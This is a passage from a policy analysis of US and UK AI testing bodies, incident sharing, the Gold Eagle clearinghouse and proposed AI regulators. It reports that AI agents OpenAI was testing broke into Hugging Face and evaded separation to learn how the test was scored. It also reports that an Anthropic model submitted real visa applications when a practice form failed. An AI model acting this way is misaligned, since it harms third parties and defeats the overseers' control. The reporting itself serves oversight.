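In June, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the new order. White House officials had already made it take down the May announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The tests continued internally. In August members of Congress began asking why the public reports had stopped.

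The center still publishes some work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a test released on October 28 that helps agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, and NIST lists guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training under the center's new name. These publications can help other evaluators, but the public cannot learn from them how dangerous a particular new model is.

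On October 12 The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official said in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to where AI decisions are made. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had himself invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to help manage the center.

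AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, published on November 8, cited two anonymous former government officials who said that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political staff might change or bury findings to please the technology industry, while others thought the arrangement could bring the center more attention and money. AP did not report that anyone had changed a finding.

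The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the center, but pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, and to a report on AI risks that he had requested from his science and technology advisers. In June, when the publications stopped, a spokeswoman had said that many agencies were carrying out the president's AI plans and that the administration was "working closely together". Coordination seems reasonable, because a decision about a model that can break into power grids needs the intelligence agencies as well as NIST, but it doesn't explain why the public can no longer read an unclassified assessment.

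### How Britain's institute compares

Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models through voluntary cooperation and has no direct regulatory power. It has far more money than the American center, whose budget AP puts at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British figure. Transformer puts the American budget at about $15 million, as Delo did, because it includes half of a $10 million government loan that covers two years.

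| | US center (CAISSI) | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million to $15 million | About six to eight times as much |
| Staff | Small | More than three times as many |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |
| Publication | Guidance and test methods continue; model assessments stopped in June 2026 | Continues to publish research |
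| Documented effect on released models | Fixes to ChatGPT Agent in 2025 | Developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses it found |

The American and British testers have worked together, and NIST lists a joint test of a model before its release. Recently the British institute has had more visible results. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on Mythos and Fable each mention several vulnerabilities found by the British and none found by the Americans. This doesn't prove that the American testers found nothing, because the companies choose what to include in these reports and the American results may have been classified. The British results do suggest that a well-funded tester can get useful access to American models without any legal power over their developers.

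The British institute has influence partly because other officials use its work. It collaborates with the National Cyber Security Centre and helps British regulators. It is also close to political leaders and the intelligence services. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency, became its interim director. A link to the head of government can help a testing body, and the institute has kept publishing despite that link. But like the American center, it depends on its government's goodwill for its independence.

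Both bodies get early access to models, though developers can withdraw it. Neither is well protected from political leaders, and the American center fared much worse in 2026. The British institute also publishes more and has a better public record of getting weaknesses fixed, but neither body can make a company act on a warning.

### Political control is a different problem from capture

Political leaders may steer the tests for their own reasons, and the result can help the industry, hurt it or favor one company over another. Some political direction is proper, since voters can remove a president but not a scientist at NIST. It becomes dangerous when leaders can hide a finding that embarrasses them or use a test to punish a company they dislike.

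The removal of Burns and the halt to publication look more like political control than capture by industry, since a captured center would be unlikely to lose its director over his ties to a leading AI company. OpenAI had been urging officials to preserve the center's power, and in June it publicly called for giving the center more money and responsibility. This may have been self-interested, because the companies know the center's staff and may prefer them to security agencies that could delay a release.

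The weakening of the June order is better evidence of industry influence. The law firm Pillsbury says the White House reportedly edited it in response to industry concerns. Sacks has also warned that overzealous testing could slow new products, whichever agency runs it. But this evidence doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Sacks may sincerely believe that slower releases would hurt the country, and nobody has shown that the rejected draft would have served the public better.

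The two problems need different protections. Public funding protects the center from companies that might threaten to stop paying, but it did not protect Burns. A fixed term for the director and a legal duty to publish would make political interference harder, but they would not stop a company from withholding its best model from the testers. Moving the center's leaders into the White House may increase both risks, because a company that wants a lenient decision could bypass the scientists and lobby the president's advisers.

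### Should the government have a right of access?

Congress could give the center a statutory right to test certain models before release. This would differ from a license because a developer would have to hand over the model but could still release it after the test.

The main argument for a government right to test models is that developers have the least reason to volunteer when a test might reveal an expensive problem. Competition also discourages volunteering. Suppose a test delays release by a month, which costs a developer $200 million in sales if its rival releases first but almost nothing if the rival also waits. Each may then skip the test, even if both would accept the delay under a common rule. Private evaluators can't fully replace a government right, because the company that invites them can also limit their access or dismiss them. They also can't use classified information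 unless the government provides it.

Opponents of a legal duty can point out that the present agreements already give the government a lot. Developers often supply models with the safeguards removed, let evaluators from several agencies take part, and discuss weaknesses openly. Under a legal duty, they might provide only the minimum their lawyers think the law requires. This concern is reasonable, but a law could specify the model version, records and time that evaluators need, and companies could still offer more.

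A right of access would also overwhelm an understaffed center. If the law made developers wait for results, a shortage of evaluators could delay harmless products for months. Fixed deadlines would limit the delay but encourage shallow tests unless Congress raised the budget. More testing would also give the government more secrets, and the Congressional Research Service warns that a store of sensitive details about frontier models could attract attackers.

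Another difficulty is that an American law might not reach foreign developers such as Moonshot, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights for anyone to download. But the center doesn't need permission to test published weights, and it has already assessed Chinese models from Z.ai and DeepSeek. Lack of access is mainly a problem with models that companies keep private, including most of the leading American ones.

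The most serious objection to compulsory testing after the events of 2026 is that a president could use it against a company he dislikes. Officials might demand more of Anthropic's models than of a friendlier rival's, or leak an unfavorable result. Yet the lack of a testing law did not protect Anthropic in June, when the government used export controls instead. A carefully written law could give companies more protection than they have now by applying the same threshold to every developer, requiring officials to give written reasons, and letting companies appeal to a court. The law would also have to limit the use of other powers, such as export controls, or officials could use those instead.

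The bills before Congress would mostly strengthen the center without giving it this right. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the center's current role into law, raise its funding to $20 million, and order a study of whether it should leave NIST. A discussion draft of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million for the center and have it license private auditors, whose recommendations companies could ignore. Legal status would make the center harder to abolish and might help it recruit. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants to go much further and let the government halt the deployment of models that could cause a catastrophe. That power would make test results much harder for companies to ignore and the testers' independence far more important.

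## Sharing AI incidents and vulnerabilities

Testers can't find every problem before a model's release, and some problems appear while the developer is still training or testing it. Somebody then has to warn the people at risk. The warning may be about a flaw that an AI model found in other people's software, an attack on an AI company, or dangerous behavior by a model.

| Information | Who usually has it first | Who needs it | Reasons for secrecy |
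|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws found with AI | The researcher or company that ran the search | The software's maker, then its users | Attackers could use the flaw before a fix exists |
| Attacks on AI companies | The company under attack | Other developers, cloud providers, security agencies | Lawsuits, embarrassment, and details that reveal the company's defenses |
| Dangerous behavior by a model | The developer, or an outsider whom the model harms | Anyone harmed, developers of similar models, safety officials, the public | Embarrassment, and clues about unreleased products |

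The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share information about software flaws and methods of attack. But a model that deceives its testers may pose no cyber threat, so a developer that reports the deception probably can't rely on that protection.

### A software flaw's path through Gold Eagle

The June 2026 executive order on AI security gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, according to Paul Hastings' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse*. The White House launched it 12 days late, on July 14, under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury manages it with help from CISA and the Department of War.

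Suppose a researcher uses an AI model to find a flaw in a free program that hundreds of banks use to open documents. She can report it through VINCE, a web platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. According to Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026), she can stay anonymous or leave her contact details if she wants to discuss the fix with the program's makers.

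Software then checks whether the flaw is real and whether somebody else has already reported it. A report that passes becomes a case in VINCE for coordinated disclosure, in which the people involved normally keep a flaw private until a fix is ready. Analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center can then work with the volunteers who maintain the program. Once a patch is ready, the banks have to install it.

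Officials have described the order of these steps differently over time. At launch, the White House called VINCE the entry point to the clearinghouse. In August, CISA described Gold Eagle as an additional reporting channel that screens reports for VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026).

Gold Eagle can't order the volunteers to write a patch or the banks to install it. It may help most by saving both groups time. Dozens of researchers can find the same flaw with AI tools, and a volunteer who has to read all their reports has less time to fix it. Officials also know which industries foreign hackers are targeting, so they can tell a bank which of 50 patches to install first.

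Analysts still have to handle the reports that remain after software removes duplicates. If 1,000 reports arrive each week, the software rejects 700, and analysts can handle only 100, the backlog grows by 200 a week. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said the CERT Coordination Center did not have enough analysts for a program of this size. She also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would be a "juicy target" for hackers. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that, at launch, officials were still building a way to send out the flaws without leaking them.

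Other experts questioned whether the government should run a clearinghouse at all. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, said private companies were already doing the job well, and that the government should rebuild CISA instead of giving the work to the Treasury. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the security company Chainguard had started their own projects to coordinate fixes. Dan Lorenc, who runs Chainguard, doubted that many people would report to Gold Eagle first but thought it could help when a flaw needs a national response. That role seems sensible because a private project can help volunteers fix a program but has less access to intelligence about who is likely to attack it.

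Gold Eagle relies on the 2015 law for legal protection. That law will expire on December 11 unless Congress extends it again, and a senior White House official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress let that happen. The law firm Wiley suggests in an alert that contracts between participants and the government might replace some of the protection. Such a contract could keep a report confidential but couldn't stop an outsider from suing.

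A lawyer warned in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) that reporting flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits, even with the law in force. The law protects the report, but not a bank that leaves a known flaw unfixed in its own systems.

The public has little evidence of what Gold Eagle has achieved. The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) announced that the clearinghouse had begun to receive and rank flaws, but gave no figures. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reported that the White House also declined to name the companies taking part. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) still found its value unclear. The agencies do not appear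 to have published a count of patched flaws since then. Moussouris wanted them to record a baseline at the start, such as how long a typical patch took before Gold Eagle, because otherwise nobody would know whether it had helped.

### What AI developers share about themselves

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in frontier AI models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and new abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. If one of them discovers a phrase that makes a chatbot ignore its safeguards, it can warn the other five before criminals try it on those companies' models.

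Such a small group leaves out many people who need the warnings. The six did not include xAI, and the agreement does not cover the hospitals and banks that run AI systems. The members also fund the forum, and no public authority can punish a member for failing to share a serious problem.

Warnings about new abilities raise the hardest antitrust question. A developer that warns its rivals that its next model can design dangerous viruses also reveals information about an unreleased product. If they all then agree to delay similar models, the agreement may protect the public, but it is also an agreement among competitors to keep products off the market. The antitrust exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was written for cyber threats and probably doesn't cover such an agreement.

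CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative produced the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025, after two exercises in 2024 with government and industry experts. One exercise simulated an attack on an AI system at a financial company. The playbook gives companies checklists of what to tell CISA about an attack on an AI system and explains how CISA will share that information. Participation is voluntary. Because the playbook is about cybersecurity, it offers little help to a developer whose model does something dangerous when no attacker is involved.

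Several proposals would create an Information Sharing and Analysis Center for AI. A bipartisan Senate working group suggested in 2024 that one might be appropriate, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research center. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the Department of Homeland Security to lead a center that would share warnings about AI security across critical infrastructure.

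These proposals imply different members. A center for developers would mostly share information about stolen models and broken safeguards, while a center for infrastructure companies would warn members such as water utilities about flaws in their AI software. Developers may hold back their most sensitive information if thousands of utilities can read it. A center could solve this with separate groups and rules on who sees what, but its staff would then have to decide quickly which warnings to share between groups.

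A center for sharing AI incidents would also need funding. A few rich developers could pay for it, but they would gain influence over what it published. If it relied on high membership dues instead, small hospitals couldn't afford to join. Federal funding avoids both problems, but the government can withdraw it. In 2025, CISA stopped funding the center that serves state and local governments, and that center now charges for membership.

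Experts still see a gap in the sharing of AI incidents and vulnerabilities. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 specialists, ranks sharing information and incidents second in importance among the priorities for AI security, but only sixth in cost-effectiveness. Some of the authors disclose that they work for a company that sells security tests to AI developers, a conflict that matters more for their advice on testing and auditing than for this ranking. The sample was small, and the ranking reflects what specialists want rather than what works.

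*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) attributes the gap to incentives. A developer pays the whole cost of preparing for an emergency, while everyone shares the benefit. Developers also prefer vague plans, because a written promise to stop a model at a certain point limits their freedom later. The paper proposes a public registry authority that would collect plans for specific emergencies from developers, cloud providers and agencies. A cloud provider might state when it would cut off a customer's runaway AI agents, and the developer could then check that its own plan did not depend on those agents staying online. A company might lose a deposit if it failed to carry out its plan. The idea is untested, and companies could write plans so easy to carry out that they would never lose the deposit.

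### The Hugging Face intrusion

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI concluded only on July 20, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them.

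Hugging Face could see what had happened to its systems, and OpenAI had the records of what its agents had done, so neither company could have explained the event alone. Hugging Face was not one of the six companies in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, so a warning sent only to those companies would not have reached the victim.

On August 26, OpenAI published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Two nonprofits that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, released their own reports the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). METR examined how the agents had reasoned and worked together, and found that agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated with each other and joined in the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the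 answers.

METR's finding is useful to other developers, since any company that tests many agents at once could have the same problem. It also came from outside OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in how the public understood the attack. But METR and Redwood have no legal power to demand a company's records. They could study the agents' reasoning only because OpenAI gave them access, and OpenAI could decide what to show them and for how long.

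A standing board would have changed who made those decisions. The Cyber Safety Review Board also lacked subpoena power, but Microsoft did not choose its members, and government lawyers decided who had to withdraw. In the Hugging Face case, the company under investigation dealt directly with its reviewers. CSET notes that METR already had working relationships with AI companies. Those relationships give it valuable experience, but a reviewer that needs access to a developer's next model has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer. Nothing suggests that METR softened its findings.

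The private inquiry was much faster. The reports appeared 44 days after the attack ended, while the Cyber Safety Review Board published its report on the Microsoft intrusion about nine months after Microsoft shut the hackers out. Speed matters when developers run similar tests every week. But the board could judge Microsoft against its competitors. A short review of one company's records can show what its agents did, but it provides less evidence about whether other developers would have stopped them.

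Outside researchers could publish early findings within weeks, and a public board could later check them, question the victim and the developer's rivals, and track whether the developer had made the promised changes. This would need a law requiring developers to preserve their records and share them on fixed terms. Without one, the next developer could refuse to share its records, and outsiders might learn only that it had refused.

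### The government's request for incident reports

In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department between May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form. When that form failed to load, it found and submitted the real one, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

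The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded by telling AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". On October 15, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and other problems. The next day, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents.

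The warning sounded like an order, but the task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Companies still had reason to listen, because the government had used export controls to block Anthropic's models in June. But without a rule, a developer has to guess which incidents count and how soon "immediately" is. Two honest companies could disagree about whether to report a model that filled in the wrong form but harmed nobody.

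Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, said on October 17 that it was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). The task force has 120 days, until February 2027, to make recommendations. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's website, says the task force has also urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. If this is correct, the offer resembles the bargain in the 2015 law and has the same weakness, because a company that expects nobody to discover an incident still does better by staying silent.

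No federal duty to report had followed by early December. When officials met the companies that month, the new deadlines concerned auditors, internal teams and an oversight committee, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The cyber incident rule that CISA has sent to the White House would not fill the gap either, because it requires victims to report serious cyber incidents. Hugging Face might have to report an attack, if the rule covered it, but the developer whose agents carried out the attack would not.

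## The White House Accord and the proposal for a supervised industry body

Six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document, on September 29, 2026. The auditors and oversight committees that AI companies discussed with officials in December come from this Accord, under which the companies police themselves with help from auditors they hire. Over the summer, the Trump administration had considered a stronger option, an industry-funded body under federal supervision, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers.

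### Four layers on one page

Suppose a company is training a model that can operate computers on its own. Under the Accord, the company should monitor what the model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. The monitoring should cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and the company should keep the model from hacking or entering other systems unexpectedly. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes any faults, and an outside auditor or evaluator makes a separate check. Both report to an independent committee of the company's board, which has to make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

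Facebook's assessor also reports to a committee of independent directors, but the FTC can remove that assessor and take Facebook to court for misleading it. The Accord gives nobody in government these powers. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. A company can therefore choose its own auditor and presumably replace a strict one with a more lenient one.

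The auditor's task, assessing whether the company's controls work as intended, may also be too narrow. PwC had much the same task at Facebook and missed the Cambridge Analytica leak.

The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the Accord, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft does let the Commerce Department's testing center examine its models, so a company that didn't sign the Accord may still accept some outside checks.

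Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It suggests only that its steps might become law over time. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The FTC might still sue a company that falsely told customers it had an independent auditor, much as it sued TRUSTe over skipped annual reviews. The agency would have little basis to sue a company that openly admitted it was behind schedule.

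The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which creates an antitrust risk. Plaintiffs have already filed suits alleging that the companies coordinated to "pace" AI development, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A White House signature does not exempt competitors from antitrust law, so the companies' lawyers may keep the standards vague or the meetings short.

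### What the companies promised in December

On December 3 officials met the six companies and set the first dates. Some of the promises were firmer than others.

| Deadline | Step | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | The companies "agreed" |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls that monitor models | The companies "agreed" to announce the plan, with no date for the controls themselves |
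| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for internal controls in place | The companies "committed" |
| January 31, 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord | The companies "will aim" to do this |

These terms come from the White House's statement. CNA reported it, and the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted it at greater length in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

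The companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to finish the standards, and perhaps long before the technical controls exist. An auditor hired this early could point out gaps in the draft standards, but would later have to judge rules it helped write. With only four weeks to find an auditor, the companies may well choose evaluators they already work with, who know the models but have a relationship to protect.

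It is unclear whether the "minimum internal standards" will be the same for all six companies. If they are, outsiders could compare the companies and see which had fallen behind. If each company writes its own, an auditor's approval could mean something different for each one. The companies have not promised to publish the standards or the auditors' reports, so customers may be unable to tell whether the standards differ.

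### The officials in charge

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, five days after the signing. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other three heads are FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would also take part.

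Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 2017 to 2020, and in that role he supervised the stockbrokers' regulator that some people want to copy for AI. Ferguson runs the agency most likely to act against false safety claims.

The task force adopted its charter on October 15. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that this started a 120-day period ending on February 12, 2027. The task force also asked the president's science advisers to assess risks in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technologies with both civilian and military uses, and the control of models and accountability for them.

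Trump told the task force to work with consumers, public-interest groups, religious organizations and infrastructure companies as well as AI developers. These groups can advise on the report but can't vote on it. Trump has also said he is considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, without naming anyone or explaining what it would do.

### Evaluators inside the company

Two of the signatories had already promised something more demanding. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that committed the company to admitting embedded outside evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment.

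An auditor who visits once a year mostly sees evidence prepared by the company. An evaluator who works inside the company could watch a model during training and talk to the engineers who are worried about it. That access would have been useful in July, when OpenAI was slow to link the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents.

American banking shows that placing examiners inside a company does not ensure effective oversight. Federal examiners have long worked full-time at the largest banks, including Wells Fargo, whose employees opened huge numbers of accounts that customers had not asked for. In 2017 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, reviewed its own performance and found that its staff had known in 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about the bank's sales incentives but had not made the bank investigate properly. Those examiners had legal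 authority over the bank. An embedded AI evaluator has even more reason to avoid a confrontation, because the company can withdraw its invitation.

### How the stockbrokers' regulator works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. Almost any firm that buys and sells securities for the public has to join, because the law requires membership in an association registered with the SEC and FINRA is the only such association for brokers. A firm that leaves can no longer do business with the public. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, which pay fees based partly on their revenue, staff and trading.

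Suppose a broker keeps buying and selling shares in a retired customer's account to earn commissions. FINRA examines the riskiest firms every year and others at least once every four years, and also receives complaints. Its examiners can demand the firm's records and question the broker under oath, and FINRA can bar him from the industry if he refuses to cooperate. If the evidence is strong, FINRA's enforcement staff file a complaint, and a panel that usually includes two people from the industry hears the case. The panel can fine the broker, suspend him or bar him permanently. He can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court.

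FINRA's board has more public governors than industry ones. Member firms elect seven governors, and small firms choose three of these, so a few large banks can't fill all the industry seats.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can return a standard to NERC, the electric grid's standards body, but cannot edit it. The SEC has more power over FINRA. Most new FINRA rules need SEC approval, and the SEC can add to, change or delete FINRA's rules through its own rulemaking. It can also remove FINRA's officers or governors for serious misconduct.

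Even with this supervision, FINRA's record is mixed. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, has repeatedly accused it of favoring the firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites Brad Bennett, a former FINRA enforcement chief, as saying that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. In such cases, the fines are too low to deter violations, even if examiners catch them.

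Kahn also reports that FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted" but did not use it in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 firms deserved the label. One year is a short test, and SLCG advises law firms that handle securities cases, but it based its estimate on public records that anyone could check.

### Hassabis's plan

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would choose a set of tests and update them regularly, perhaps every quarter at first. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, wherever its developer was based and whether or not the developer published its weights. Weaker models, including most from startups and universities, would be exempt.

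A developer would give the body its model up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some tests would be for deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Developers would help write the first tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass without making it safer.

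Sharing would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body might coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

Hassabis did not explain who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory. If a board that depends on industry money made that decision, the voluntary stage could last for years. Because the models keep changing, developers could also argue in good faith at any point that the tests needed more work. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now leads a safety nonprofit, accepted the practical case for a voluntary start but said the plan needed a precise path to mandatory rules. He also wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

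Another weakness is that the review comes shortly before release. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, so the review could not have prevented it. The Accord is better on this point because its monitoring starts during training.

According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei favored a stronger regulator, a federal agency like the one for aviation, that could block model releases from the agency's first day. Such an agency would not need to wait for companies to volunteer, but it would have to start using its power while the science of testing was still weak.

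### The Treasury's version

The administration was already working on its own plan. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reported that Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. AI developers had complained that the government followed no clear rules when it intervened against Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Wall Street firms wanted protection from AI-enabled cyberattacks. Under the proposal, both industries would help set the standards.

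The proposal reached Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, but much of it was still undecided in July, including the kinds of tests, the funding and the SEC's exact role. Meanwhile, David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser and a frequent opponent of technology regulation, thought Hassabis's similar plan had merit and preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI, according to Kahn.

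Officials then circulated a draft executive order. The order had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The Accord that followed in September kept the outside checks but dropped the supervised body, so each company now hires its own auditor.

An executive order could have created only a voluntary body. The SEC's power over brokers comes from securities laws, and an AI model is not a security, so Congress would probably have to pass a new law to require developers to join. Congress could also choose a supervisor other than the SEC. Kahn writes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate power to self-regulatory bodies, but Congress gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission comparable authority over NERC.

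The choice of supervisor matters because the supervisor has to notice when the industry's rules are too weak. The energy commission's staff understood power grids well enough to see that NERC's monitoring standard had left out login systems. The SEC knows brokers and corporate disclosure well, but it would have to hire many experts before it could tell a weak test for biological weapons from a strong one.

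### Speed and expertise

Supporters say an industry body could keep up with AI better than an ordinary agency. *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, makes this argument, although the Examiner had published a call to abolish such bodies a year earlier. An industry body could also pay salaries closer to the industry's and buy the computing power that large tests need, which the Commerce Department center's small budget does not allow.

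The speed advantage, however, depends on how the body's standards are written and approved. NERC's standards were slow even though the industry wrote them. The SEC normally has 45 days to decide on a proposed FINRA rule after publishing it, and up to 240 if it opens a full proceeding. An AI body that updated its tests every quarter could not wait 240 days for approval. One solution is to let new tests take effect at once and give the supervisor a short period to suspend them, as the SEC does with some of FINRA's routine changes.

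Courts may also require a slower process when a private body punishes a company. In November 2024 a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision. If a similar rule applied to AI, a developer whose model failed the tests could probably ask a federal agency to review the result before losing access to the market. That review would protect companies from an unfair private regulator, but it would take time and require an agency that understood the tests. Conservative legal groups such as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) have also raised constitutional objections to copying FINRA for AI.

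### Who pays, and who can leave

The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, published a detailed assessment of these proposals, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a week after Hassabis's essay became public. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) considered a FINRA-like body a reasonable starting point but compared industry funding to the way banks paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that had packaged home loans into bonds paid an agency to rate them, and could switch to another if that agency was too strict. The agencies gave their top rating to many bonds that later failed.

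A single compulsory body would avoid part of this problem, since a developer could not shop for a more lenient one. But FINRA collects fees from thousands of firms, while an AI body might depend on five or six. If six companies paid equal shares and one left during the voluntary stage, the body would lose a sixth of its budget. That risk could make its staff reluctant to fail a company's newest model.

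Public governors can help, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that a board's independence can weaken as its public members develop new conflicts of interest. For example, a professor who joins as an outsider might later accept research money from a developer. The researchers want companies to promise money and model access together for several years, including access to models used only internally, so that a company could not punish a bad result by quietly withdrawing either one.

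### Secrets, allies and unsettled science

FINRA's examiners find evidence of fraud, which they can usually publish eventually. But an AI body's examiners might find that a model can explain how to make a virus deadlier. Publishing the details would be dangerous, and even the test questions could help an attacker. Foreign spies would also have a strong reason to break into the body, because it would have early access to every leading developer's models.

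Nguyen and colleagues recommend deciding who may see what before the first such discovery. The public would get an unclassified rating, the developer would get the confidential findings, and only cleared officials would see the most dangerous details. A small group from the intelligence agencies could tell the body about real threats without writing its tests. This seems sensible, although the public would still have to trust that the rating matched the secret evidence behind it.

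Foreign governments may not trust an American body that American companies fund. Kahn thinks the body could still gain influence abroad if developers had to pass its tests to sell in the United States, since many countries already rely on American decisions about new drugs. The comparison is imperfect because the Food and Drug Administration is a government agency. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* questions why China would follow an American standard. Kahn also notes that a model built only for a foreign army would not need access to the American market.

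The science of testing is also unsettled. A test becomes useless once every leading model gets a nearly perfect score, and developers change their models after release. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one version of a model on one day. This suits a product that changes every month, but examiners who check only the company's procedures could repeat PwC's mistake at Facebook. An AI body probably also needs to test what the model does.

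### Smaller rivals

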